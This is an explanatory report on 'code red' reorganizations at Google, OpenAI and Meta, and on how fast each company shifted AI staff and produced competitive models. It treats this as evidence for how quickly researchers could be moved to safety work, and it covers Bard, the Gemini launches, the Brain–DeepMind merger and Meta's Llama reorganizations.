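# "Code red" reorganizations at Google, Meta and OpenAI, and what they show about moving AI researchers to safety work

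## What is a "code red", and how can its speed be measured?

In the technology industry, a code red is a company's declaration that one problem takes priority over other work. The company usually moves staff onto the problem and delays other projects. Google's management declared one in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared one three years later, when Google's models had caught up. Meta mostly reorganized its teams. All three companies wanted more people working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) sooner than ordinary planning would have allowed.

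The episodes are also the best record of how quickly an AI company can change what its researchers do. Nearly all of them concerned capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make models more able or more useful. Safety work covers making models behave as intended, testing them for dangers, monitoring them and securing them. Any assessment of whether a company could move its researchers to safety work in an emergency therefore has to begin with commercial emergencies. The speed of each one can be measured in several ways, which give different answers.

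### From hospital alarm to engineering practice

Hospitals announce colour codes over loudspeakers to tell staff quickly what has happened without panicking visitors. In most American, Canadian and Australian hospitals, code red means fire. The other colours vary from place to place, which makes them less useful for alerting staff quickly. Around 2000, Californian hospitals were using 47 different codes for infant abduction.

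The Engineering Manager's *Code Yellow, Code Red*, an essay by an executive at the software company Provet, draws on Steven Levy's history of Google to trace the practice in software engineering to a yellow tank top owned by Wayne Rosing, a Google engineering director. Whoever wore the shirt could pull any Google employee off their current project with a tap on the shoulder. Google was using "code red" a decade before ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Code Red* (2012) reproduced a photograph of a "Code Red" shirt mounted behind a plaque about breaking the glass in an emergency. Richard Hay, who had shared the picture, explained that red meant "all hands on deck", while under a code yellow people could still go home and sleep. Other firms adopted the terms, including LinkedIn, where Kehoe and Palino's *Code-Yellow* (2019) presented code yellow as a standard process for rescuing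 teams in trouble.

The Engineering Manager distinguishes a code yellow, which lasts weeks to months and takes priority over normal work, from a code red, which lasts days to weeks, runs around the clock and stops normal work altogether. Microsoft's code red of November 2026, which followed a 24-hour failure of its email and office services, is close to this older engineering sense. In *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026), Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the company freezes unrelated engineering projects and puts all available teams on the goal. George Gerchow, a security executive, adds that "declaring it is the easy part" and that the hard part comes months later, when managers of the postponed projects want their people back.

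On the engineers' scale, the AI companies' code reds look more like code yellows. Grant and Metz, who first reported Google's declaration in The New York Times, described reassignments lasting until a conference the following May, about five months away. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, described OpenAI's code red as an eight-week mandate. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, defined the term for reporters as marshalling resources in one area and deciding what could be "deprioritized".

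OpenAI's own scale runs from yellow through orange to red, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*, which does not give the thresholds between levels. The company reached orange in October 2025, two months before its red. Gizmodo, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that executives cited competitive pressure on ChatGPT and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that there was also a code red earlier in 2025, over the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and that he expects one or perhaps two a year "for a long time". At that frequency, a code red is closer to a management routine than to an emergency measure. The Engineering Manager warns that frequent use makes the signal less effective, though Altman clearly thinks the habit is healthy.

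### Labs and product groups

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization and became a consumer company almost by accident, through ChatGPT's success. When ChatGPT appeared, Google had two research groups: Google Brain, its in-house team, and DeepMind, a London laboratory it bought in 2014 for roughly $500 million (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google later merged the two into Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a long-standing research laboratory called FAIR and in 2025 added Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI.

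A research lab looks for new methods and trains new models. A product group turns a model into something people can use, then runs and repairs it. The two kinds of work take very different amounts of time. Product engineers can put an existing model behind a chat window in weeks. A new frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) needs data, months of training on large amounts of compute (processing capacity), and then testing. In December 2022, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, that Grant and Metz judged able to rival ChatGPT, so the fastest way to a release was product work.

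The boundary has since faded. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, oversees model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. At OpenAI, Simo ran applications until she told staff in July 2026 that she would step down because of illness. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes her departure as leaving the organization chart in flux.

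### Four things that press reports run together

"Google declares code red and reassigns teams" may describe as many as four separate actions, and a company can take any of them with little or none of the others.

A **declaration** is a statement by leaders about what has priority. On its own, it doesn't change anyone's work. The Engineering Manager uses the term "performative escalation" for cases where meetings and dashboards multiply but people continue with their previous tasks.

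A **reorganization** changes teams and reporting lines. The August 2026 changes at Google DeepMind were certainly a reorganization. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked them to model delays and a run of departures. But a researcher who was training Gemini models before the announcement may well have continued the same work under a different manager.

A **redirection** is a real change in a researcher's work. Rosing's tank top is an example of redirection without reorganization, since an engineer who was tapped on the shoulder went to help someone else but kept the same manager.

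A **surge** is a redirection in which people are expected to return to their previous work. OpenAI ordered one in its December 2025 memo, which temporarily reassigned teams, and Google's plan to reassign teams until May was also a surge on paper. If nobody returns, a surge has become a lasting redirection. The difference matters a lot for safety work, because eight weeks of help from reassigned engineers might be enough to close a security hole but would do little for a research question that needs two years of attention.

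### The measures

Measuring the speed of a code red requires choosing a start and a finish, and several choices of each are reasonable. The table gives four intervals and two quantities, with values for an invented company, Larkmoor, which employs 1,000 researchers. A rival releases a striking chatbot on 1 March. Larkmoor's chief executive orders a response on 8 March, and 200 researchers start on it a week later. On 5 April Larkmoor releases its own chatbot, built on a model that its lab had finished the year before. It does not have a model that matches the rival's until 8 March of the following year.

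| Measure | Starts | Ends | Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to order | Outside event that prompts the response | Leaders' order | 7 days |
| Order to new work | Leaders' order | Reassigned staff begin the new work | 7 days |
| Time to first release | Leaders' order | First public product attributed to the order | 28 days |
| Time to a competitive model | Leaders' order | Model that matches leading rivals on tests of the time | 365 days |
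| Share of staff moved | | | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Length of stay | Start of the new work | Return to earlier work | 8 weeks for 160 people; the other 40 stayed |

A journalist could defend saying that Larkmoor took four weeks to respond, or that it took a year. The last two rows matter as much as the dates. The 160 people who went back after eight weeks contributed 1,280 person-weeks, while the 40 who stayed contributed about 2,040 by the time the competitive model appeared. A fifth of the people who moved therefore did more than half of the work, which would not be clear from a headline about 200 reassigned researchers.

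Every row is harder to apply to real companies, and the trigger is one example. *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Microsoft's outage began on 12 November 2026 and that Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible, sent his code red memo on 20 November, which makes the interval eight days at most. But the defect behind the outage dated from July, and another executive told an internal review that the component involved had accumulated about a decade's worth of tolerated failures. The response looks much slower when counted from the first warning. OpenAI's colour scale creates a similar problem at the other end of the interval, because a count that begins with the code red of December 2025 leaves out anyone who had already changed work under the code orange of October.

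The share of staff moved depends on the denominator. Two hundred people might be a fifth of a research lab but a tiny fraction of the company that owns it. Whether a model counts as "competitive" depends on who chose the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks put it at 70.9%, against 53.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such figures are useful, but companies choose which comparisons to publish at launch, so results from outside testers deserve more weight. Companies report least about how long reassigned staff stay. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI hoped to leave its code red in January 2026, and Altman has said that earlier ones lasted six or eight weeks. Both statements concern the length of the code red, not when any particular engineer returned to an old project.

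### What each kind of evidence can prove

The best evidence of who changed work is the author list of a technical report, the paper that a company may publish alongside a new model. If someone who used to publish on protein folding is listed as a contributor to a language model, that person's work changed at some point in between. Author lists are the only common source that names individuals, but they are published after the change and don't show when it happened. They can also give the same credit for a month of help as for a year, and a company can leave the names out.

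Leaked memos come next. They are the best evidence of what leaders ordered and when, though they don't prove that anyone moved as a result. They also often preserve details that headlines omit. "Microsoft declares code red" suggests a company-wide emergency, but Henderson wrote that this was the highest priority work "for our team". For Google, Grant and Metz had both a memo and an audio recording, which is unusually good evidence.

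Companies' own posts are the third-best source on this question. No source is better for the date of a release or the name of a new boss, but the posts are weak on motives and on anything that went badly.

Anonymous accounts from employees rank below these. They are often the only source on what slowed a move down or how the work felt from inside, and several that agree provide some evidence. Fortune's unnamed sources described OpenAI's offices during the code red as focused and free of panic, which matches what Altman said in public. But readers cannot tell who those people were or which teams they could see.

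Later interviews are the weakest of the five, because executives speak with hindsight and are promoting their companies. They can still reveal unreported facts, as with the DeepSeek code red. Press retellings are weaker still, because details become more definite with repetition. Grant and Metz attributed the 2022 declaration to "Google's management". By December 2025, Search Engine Land was reporting that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had declared it himself and called ChatGPT an existential threat to Google Search.

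### Why a release after an order may owe little to it

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman's memo. Simo told Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, and other reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months". Executives also said that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, which means it was finished before the memo. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) explains that OpenAI develops several releases at the same time. Rogelberg, writing the week after the release, was therefore mostly mistaken to take the model as a sign that the "blitz" was paying off.

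A company accused of panic has every motive to deny it, but there is better evidence here than the denial. OpenAI named some of the testers, including the legal software firm Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, and those firms could have contradicted it. Stronger evidence comes from the code red memo itself, in which Altman promised staff a new reasoning model "next week", so the release was already scheduled when he gave the order. Simo acknowledged that the extra resources had helped with the launch, so the order may have made the release easier without being the reason for it.

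GPT-5.1 came out less than a month before GPT-5.2. If a company releases a model every 30 days, an order issued on a random day will precede the next release by 15 days on average, even if every employee ignores it. A ten-day gap is therefore almost no evidence that the order had an effect. Attributing a product to an order requires more evidence, such as signs that the work began after the order, or that the order changed the date or contents of an earlier plan. It also helps to check how long the product takes to build. A company could build a new interface for an existing model within a month of an order, but it could not train a frontier model from scratch in that time.

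The opposite mistake, giving an order too little credit, is easier to overlook. A model released 12 or 15 months after an order may owe a great deal to the people who changed work in the first weeks after it, but by then the company has usually reorganized again, and the latest reorganization gets the credit.

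## How long did Google take to turn its code red into a competitive model?

Google released a chatbot three months after its code red, using a model it already had when the code red began. It took almost a year to release a model plausibly comparable to OpenAI's best, and almost three years to release one that beat its main rivals. Both later models came from Google DeepMind, and the recovery is usually credited to the April 2023 merger of Google's two labs. The merger did help, though probably less than is usually claimed.

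### What the order changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Grant and Metz's article about the code red appeared on 21 December. Google declared the code red between those dates, so counting from 21 December understates how long it took to produce a competitive model by up to three weeks.

According to the memo and recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Teams from research, trust and safety (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content) and other departments had been reassigned to help develop and release AI prototypes and products until the May conference. Google had also told employees to build image-making tools like OpenAI's DALL-E. Grant and Metz did not say how many people were involved.

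The plans on the recording were fairly cautious. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, executives talked about selling LaMDA, Google's conversational model, to other companies as a cloud service and using it for simple customer support. They also considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning them that the output might be false or offensive.

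By January, Google had greatly expanded its plans and meant to show a search engine with chatbot features and about 20 other AI projects before the end of 2023, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023), which summarizes further reporting by The New York Times. The projects included an image studio, a code generator and MakerSuite, a tool for businesses to build AI prototypes in a web browser. Bloomberg's sources described an instruction to add generative AI, within months, to every Google service with more than a billion users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* relays one employee's description of the result as "throwing spaghetti at the wall".

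A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged more internal testing of its AI products, and that most employees spent no extra time on AI. Google had a motive to play down the code red, but the statement is believable for a company with roughly 190,000 employees. It is hard to reconcile this statement with later retellings. For example, The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company* describes a company-wide order to pause existing projects and focus entirely on AI.

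The code red may have affected more employees through incentives than through reassignments. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork, understood it to mean that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on some goal related to AI. A company can change incentives this way for thousands of people without reassigning any of them.

### Did Pichai issue a code red?

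In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), recorded at the end of March, Pichai laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." He said that other people had probably sent emails declaring one, and that he was certainly asking teams to move with urgency. He denied declaring the code red himself but did not dispute that teams had new work.

Pichai returned to the subject at a Salesforce conference in October 2025. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* interpreted his remarks as confirming the intense pressure inside Google after ChatGPT's launch. Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?* reported that he said Google had been developing its own chatbot but the technology wasn't ready, and that he gave OpenAI credit for releasing first. This fits with what he said in 2023. His remarks also make little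 difference to the timing, because the reassignments had started by 21 December, regardless of who first used the words "code red".

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019. According to The New York Times' sources, they came back for several meetings to review the AI product strategy, approve plans and pitch ideas for putting a chatbot into search. Page's involvement seems to have stayed at about that level, while Brin's grew. Pichai told Hard Fork that Brin had been spending time with the engineers, and later described him sitting with them, "sweating out the details of the model". Brin was still there in 2026, when a DeepMind engineer called him "incredibly hands-on" in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). His change of work lasted more than three years and is among the best documented of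 the code red.

### The first products used models that Google already had

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 47 days after the code red became public. An example in its promotional material credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

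Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 90 days after the code red. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Reviewers were lukewarm. Pichai told Hard Fork that Bard ran on one of Google's smaller models, a lightweight version of LaMDA, which Google had first shown in public in 2021. He compared the launch to entering a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars.

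The 90 days therefore included no training of a new large model. Google spent the time on the product's interface, testing, what Pichai called a "trust and safety layer", and approvals, which it had sped up with a "green lane" for reviewing AI products. Pichai said that he could have released some of these products earlier and had chosen to wait. This may be true, but a chief executive would also have reason to say it after a weak launch. Within weeks, Google moved Bard to PaLM, a larger and more capable model that also predated ChatGPT. Google researchers had described PaLM in April 2022.

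At the conference on 10 May, day 140, Pichai introduced generative features in nearly all of Google's products, according to the introduction to *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), an interview recorded the next day. Google showed an experimental search page with AI-written answers, writing tools for email and documents, and a new model, PaLM 2, which now powered Bard. PaLM 2 is the one uncertain case. Google could have trained it after the order, since it later trained a mid-sized model in weeks, but a successor to PaLM was probably on its way regardless of ChatGPT.

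Google had told teams to have AI products ready for a conference in May, and the surge met that goal. But the products weren't as good as ChatGPT with GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released in March 2023. More product engineering would not have closed the gap, because Google needed a better model.

### Why Google had two labs

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, a July 2023 podcast interview with The Verge, he said the founders sold to Google because their research would need far more compute, and Google had more computers than anyone. The terms of the sale left DeepMind free to pursue general AI, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and to use AI in science. When Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, DeepMind became a separate Alphabet company, outside Google. The Verge had reported before the interview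 that DeepMind lost a years-long bid for greater independence.

Brain stayed inside Google and, as Hassabis described it, somewhat closer to products. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and built the widely used programming tools TensorFlow and JAX. DeepMind was best known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It had produced AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. To show that the arrangement had worked, Hassabis cited more than 20 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and a lab that judges itself by landmark papers has little reason to spend a year making a chatbot reliable.

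Early in the interview, Hassabis called the cultures of the two labs "quite different", but when the host later asked about a clash, he said they were much more alike than outsiders had reported. He was by then responsible for making the merger work, so his first answer is probably the more candid.

Researchers at Brain and DeepMind had worked together on individual projects for a decade. DeepMind also had an applied team that, by Hassabis's count, had contributed to hundreds of launches in Google products, and DeepMind's systems had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30%. DeepMind had adopted Brain's JAX around 2020, so a researcher who moved from one lab to the other had to learn new systems and habits but already knew the basic tools.

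Compute was a harder problem, because by 2022 Google was paying for two large language model programmes and each got only part of its chips. DeepMind had built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then the smaller but better-trained Chinchilla, and a chatbot called Sparrow. Google's own researchers had built PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Hassabis said Google's tradition of letting "many flowers bloom" had suited exploratory research, but that AI had entered more of an engineering phase, in which even Google had to choose which projects to back.

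### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, 120 days after the code red became public, Pichai announced the merger in a memo to staff that Google also published. The Brain team left Google Research and joined DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The rest of Google Research stayed separate under James Manyika and kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist of both organizations. His first project was to be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. Multimodal models handle images, sound and video as well as text.

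Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two people familiar with the change who said that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be right. In practice, Hassabis alone ran the combined lab, while Dean, who had headed the other side of the merger, worked on its most important model.

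In his own memo, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis named the leaders under him. Koray Kavukcuoglu from DeepMind led research. Zoubin Ghahramani from Brain joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu, and Eli Collins from Google ran product. A scientific board with members from both sides was to oversee research, but Hassabis and four colleagues still had to choose its members.

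The preparations began before April. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". Alba and Love point out that in February Alphabet had moved DeepMind from "Other Bets", its category for speculative businesses, to corporate costs.

Integration continued for months after the announcement. In July, Hassabis told The Verge that the structure was still evolving and that he had wanted to avoid breaking anything that worked. He said the lab would be a single entity by the end of the summer, which would be about five months after the memo.

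### How the merged lab built Gemini

At the May conference, 20 days after the merger, Pichai said that Gemini was already in training. A project of that size takes more than 20 days to plan, staff and start, so the two labs must have begun working on it together before the merger formalized the change.

Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), shows how much each side contributed. The team decided how much text to train on using a rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla. Brain supplied JAX and Pathways, the software that let one program run the whole training process. For images, the team drew on DeepMind's Flamingo and two Google Research models, CoCa and PaLI.

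The author list is just as mixed. It includes Rohan Anil and Paul Barham from Brain, and Sebastian Borgeaud and Jean-Baptiste Alayrac from DeepMind. All four had already worked on large models or the systems for training them, so the merger changed their work little. It also includes David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo and the game-playing systems that followed. Their names on a language model's report are evidence that some researchers did move to a different kind of work. The team was split between London and Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, eight time zones apart.

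Much of the work was keeping the machines running. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest version, on its own chips, called TPUs, in several data centres at once. The chips came in groups of 4,096, and at that scale hardware failures were routine. The team also expected that every week or two a faulty chip would corrupt a calculation without raising an error. By keeping spare copies of the model in memory, the engineers raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97%, so the same chips did about a seventh more training. Few of the people who can do this work are AI researchers in the usual sense, and an order that moved only researchers would not have produced Gemini.

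### Was Gemini 1.0 as good as GPT-4?

Google launched Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, day 350 (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023, *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public*). Google's main claim was about the model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Google's *Introducing Gemini* reported a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the test's creators put at 89.8%. GPT-4's published score was 86.4%.

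The two models had taken the exam under different conditions. GPT-4 had seen five worked examples and then answered each question once. Ultra had reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer, given without any reasoning, was used. A table in the original version of *Gemini* gives the results under matching conditions.

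| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 scores higher in the first row and Ultra in the second. Google's launch post compared Ultra's better score with GPT-4's worse one, and critics noticed at once. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed but judged the benchmark results solid overall. *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it misleading, though it wrongly described the 32 attempts as 32 examples.

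Ultra and GPT-4 were close on other tests. Ultra led by 0.3 points on competition mathematics problems and by 0.5 on hard reasoning tasks. It led by 7.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test, but by only 1.0 on a new programming test that Google had kept off the internet. The second figure is more trustworthy because the older test's answers may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 led by 7.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. However, Google's researchers found that a hundred extra training steps on certain web pages would have raised Ultra's score from 87.8% to 96.0%, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 had better common sense. Overall, Ultra seems to have roughly matched GPT-4.

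Users couldn't try Ultra at launch, however. Google put the mid-sized Gemini Pro into Bard and held Ultra back for further testing until 8 February 2024, day 414. Pro was comparable to GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent comparison, found it slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's launch video also seemed to show Gemini responding to speech and moving images in real time, but staff had used still pictures and typed prompts. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo a month before the launch, and GPT-4, the model Ultra matched, was almost 11 months old by the time the public could use Ultra.

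### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

In February 2024 Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which Pichai called "completely unacceptable" in a memo. In May Google's AI-written search answers advised people to eat rocks. Insiders told Big Technology that Pichai's organizational changes and his tone after these mistakes had helped Google work faster and make fewer mistakes in 2025.

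Those changes went well beyond the original merger and brought several product teams into a lab that Hassabis had once kept apart from Google's products. In April 2024 Pichai moved the model-building teams remaining in Google Research into Google DeepMind, along with staff who worked on responsible AI. He moved the Gemini app team there in October 2024, and the people who ran Google's tools for outside developers followed in early 2025. In June 2025 he made Kavukcuoglu the company's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him and responsible for AI in products, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

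The models improved steadily. Gemini 1.5, from February 2024, could take in far more text at once than its rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, topped a popular leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. Gemini 3 followed on 18 November 2025. According to Nolan, it outperformed all its rivals, and it led OpenAI to declare its own code red. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, confirmed that Google had the top model in his rankings for a time.

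| Milestone | Date | Days after 21 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bard opens to the public | 21 March 2023 | 90 |
| Gemini 1.0 announced, with Ultra roughly equal to GPT-4 | 6 December 2023 | 350 |
| Public can use Gemini Ultra | 8 February 2024 | 414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro leads a voting leaderboard | 25 March 2025 | 825 |
| Gemini 3 leads in independent testing | 18 November 2025 | 1,063 |

The most defensible answer is 414 days, a little under 14 months. This figure excludes models that nobody outside the company could use or test, and it doesn't require the model to lead the field, which is a higher standard than being competitive. Anyone who thinks a competitive model has to match the newest rival, rather than last year's, would choose a later row.

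### The departures of 2026

Gemini kept gaining users after the release of Gemini 3. In May 2026 Google counted 900 million regular users, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). But Google's models were already losing ground to competitors'. That month Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August, although Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4. Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google's strongest available model then ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

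Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize programming ability. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were working on agents that write software. If the engineer is right, the code red eventually hurt Google, because the company had defined the emergency as ChatGPT and was still concentrating on ChatGPT more than two years later, when its rivals had turned to coding agents. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and said its teams were focused on it.

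In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. Employees' reasons included frustration at being behind, the hope of getting rich at companies that were about to go public, and, for some, anger about a contract with the Pentagon. Some were also exhausted after three and a half years of emergency, even if the company no longer called it that. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and doubted that permanent "crunch time" works.

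On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dean left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. Google invested in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4%. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai described this as "stepping up" in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, while Axios used the headline *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu took over, without the title of chief executive.

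Accounts differ on how much changed for the researchers. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Engineers in London told Nolan that the change continued a gradual transfer of power to Mountain View and reduced the lab's independence, which Google disputed.

### Did the merger cause the recovery?

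There is a good case that the merger helped with Gemini 1.0. PaLM 2 was Google's best model before the merger could have had any effect. On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt and one answer per question, the largest PaLM 2 scored 78.4%, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Seven months later, Gemini Ultra closed about two thirds of that gap by scoring 83.7%. It used ideas and people from both labs, and Hassabis was already crediting the combination in July 2023.

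But Ultra also used much more compute. Its technical report describes a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. Some of that increase probably came from the merger, since a single lab could put its chips behind one large model, whereas the two labs had each been training their own. This is the strongest argument for the merger, but it's mostly about compute, and Pichai could in principle have given one lab the chips without merging the two. The other lab's researchers might not have accepted that, though.

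The case is much weaker for Gemini 3, which came 31 months after the merger, when much else had changed. Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips, rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, and the plan for 2026 was $205 billion, according to a CNBC commentary excerpted in The Week's *Google* (2026). Spending alone can't explain why Google overtook competitors whose budgets were also rising fast. But Google also had its own chips, which few rivals could match. Fortune (2025) linked the surge in Alphabet's shares in November 2025 to demand for those chips as well as enthusiasm for the company's AI.

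In August 2024, Google also brought back Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. The deal, which included some of his colleagues, was reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and Google made him a leader of Gemini. The models that put Google in front came after his return, but so did the neglect of coding, so his presence can't be the whole explanation either.

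Google's loss of its lead in 2026 is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who credits the merger. The two labs were as united in the summer of 2026 as in November 2025, and more closely tied to Google's products, yet Google fell from first place to behind at least five competitors in about nine months. A merger can stop two groups from competing for the same chips, but it doesn't help them choose the right target, and if a unified lab chooses wrongly, there is no second lab working on something else. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan expected Google to respond as it usually does when something underperforms, with "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of compute and priorities.

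## Why did Meta keep reorganizing its AI staff, and what did each change produce?

Meta reorganized or reassigned its AI staff eight times between February 2023 and May 2026, usually after a rival's success or a disappointing model of its own. Most of these changes gave people a new manager but left their work largely the same. Two went further: in the summer of 2025 Meta hired a small team from competitors and put it in charge of the rest of its AI staff, and in the spring of 2026 it ordered thousands of its own engineers onto AI projects. The hiring led to a competitive model in about nine months. The effect of the compulsory transfers on Meta's models is much less clear, and Meta began to undo them within weeks.

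| Date | Change | Trigger | Leaders | Next major language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | New product group for generative AI | ChatGPT | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Llama 2, July 2023 |
| 18 January 2024 | FAIR joins the product group's division | Competition for researchers | Chris Cox, over both | Llama 3, April 2024 |
| Late January 2025 | Task forces study DeepSeek | DeepSeek's R1 model | Al-Dahle | Llama 4, April 2025 |
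| 27 May 2025 | Product teams split from model teams | Slow product releases | Connor Hayes; Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel | None before the next change |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Poor reception of Llama 4 | Alexandr Wang, with Nat Friedman | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| 19 August 2025 | The new lab divides into four teams | Arrival of many new hires | Wang | Muse Spark |
| 22 October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | Slow decisions | Wang | Muse Spark |
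| March to May 2026 | Compulsory transfers to AI teams | Need for training data; plans to shrink teams | Maher Saba, for the largest unit | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |

### Llama leaves the research lab

Some of Meta's executives knew the company was behind before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, wrote on an internal message board that Meta had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows, and processes" for AI, according to Prakash (2023). Meta did have a research lab, FAIR, which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had founded in 2013. Its researchers published openly and chose most of their own problems. Since 2022 FAIR had been part of Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses.

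A FAIR team based largely in Paris released the first Llama model on 24 February 2023. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a product group for generative AI under Ahmad Al-Dahle, who reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Zuckerberg said the group would bring together teams from across the company that already worked on the technology, so for many of them the work changed little. The more important change was that the product group took over Llama from FAIR and ran the work on the next three versions.

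By June, Meta was showing staff its first results, including a tool for editing Instagram photos with text prompts and an internal assistant called Metamate (Fortune, 2023). Llama 2 came out on 18 July, 141 days after Zuckerberg's announcement, and a chatbot called Meta AI followed in September. Llama 2 was free for most commercial uses and developers liked it, but it wasn't as good as GPT-4.

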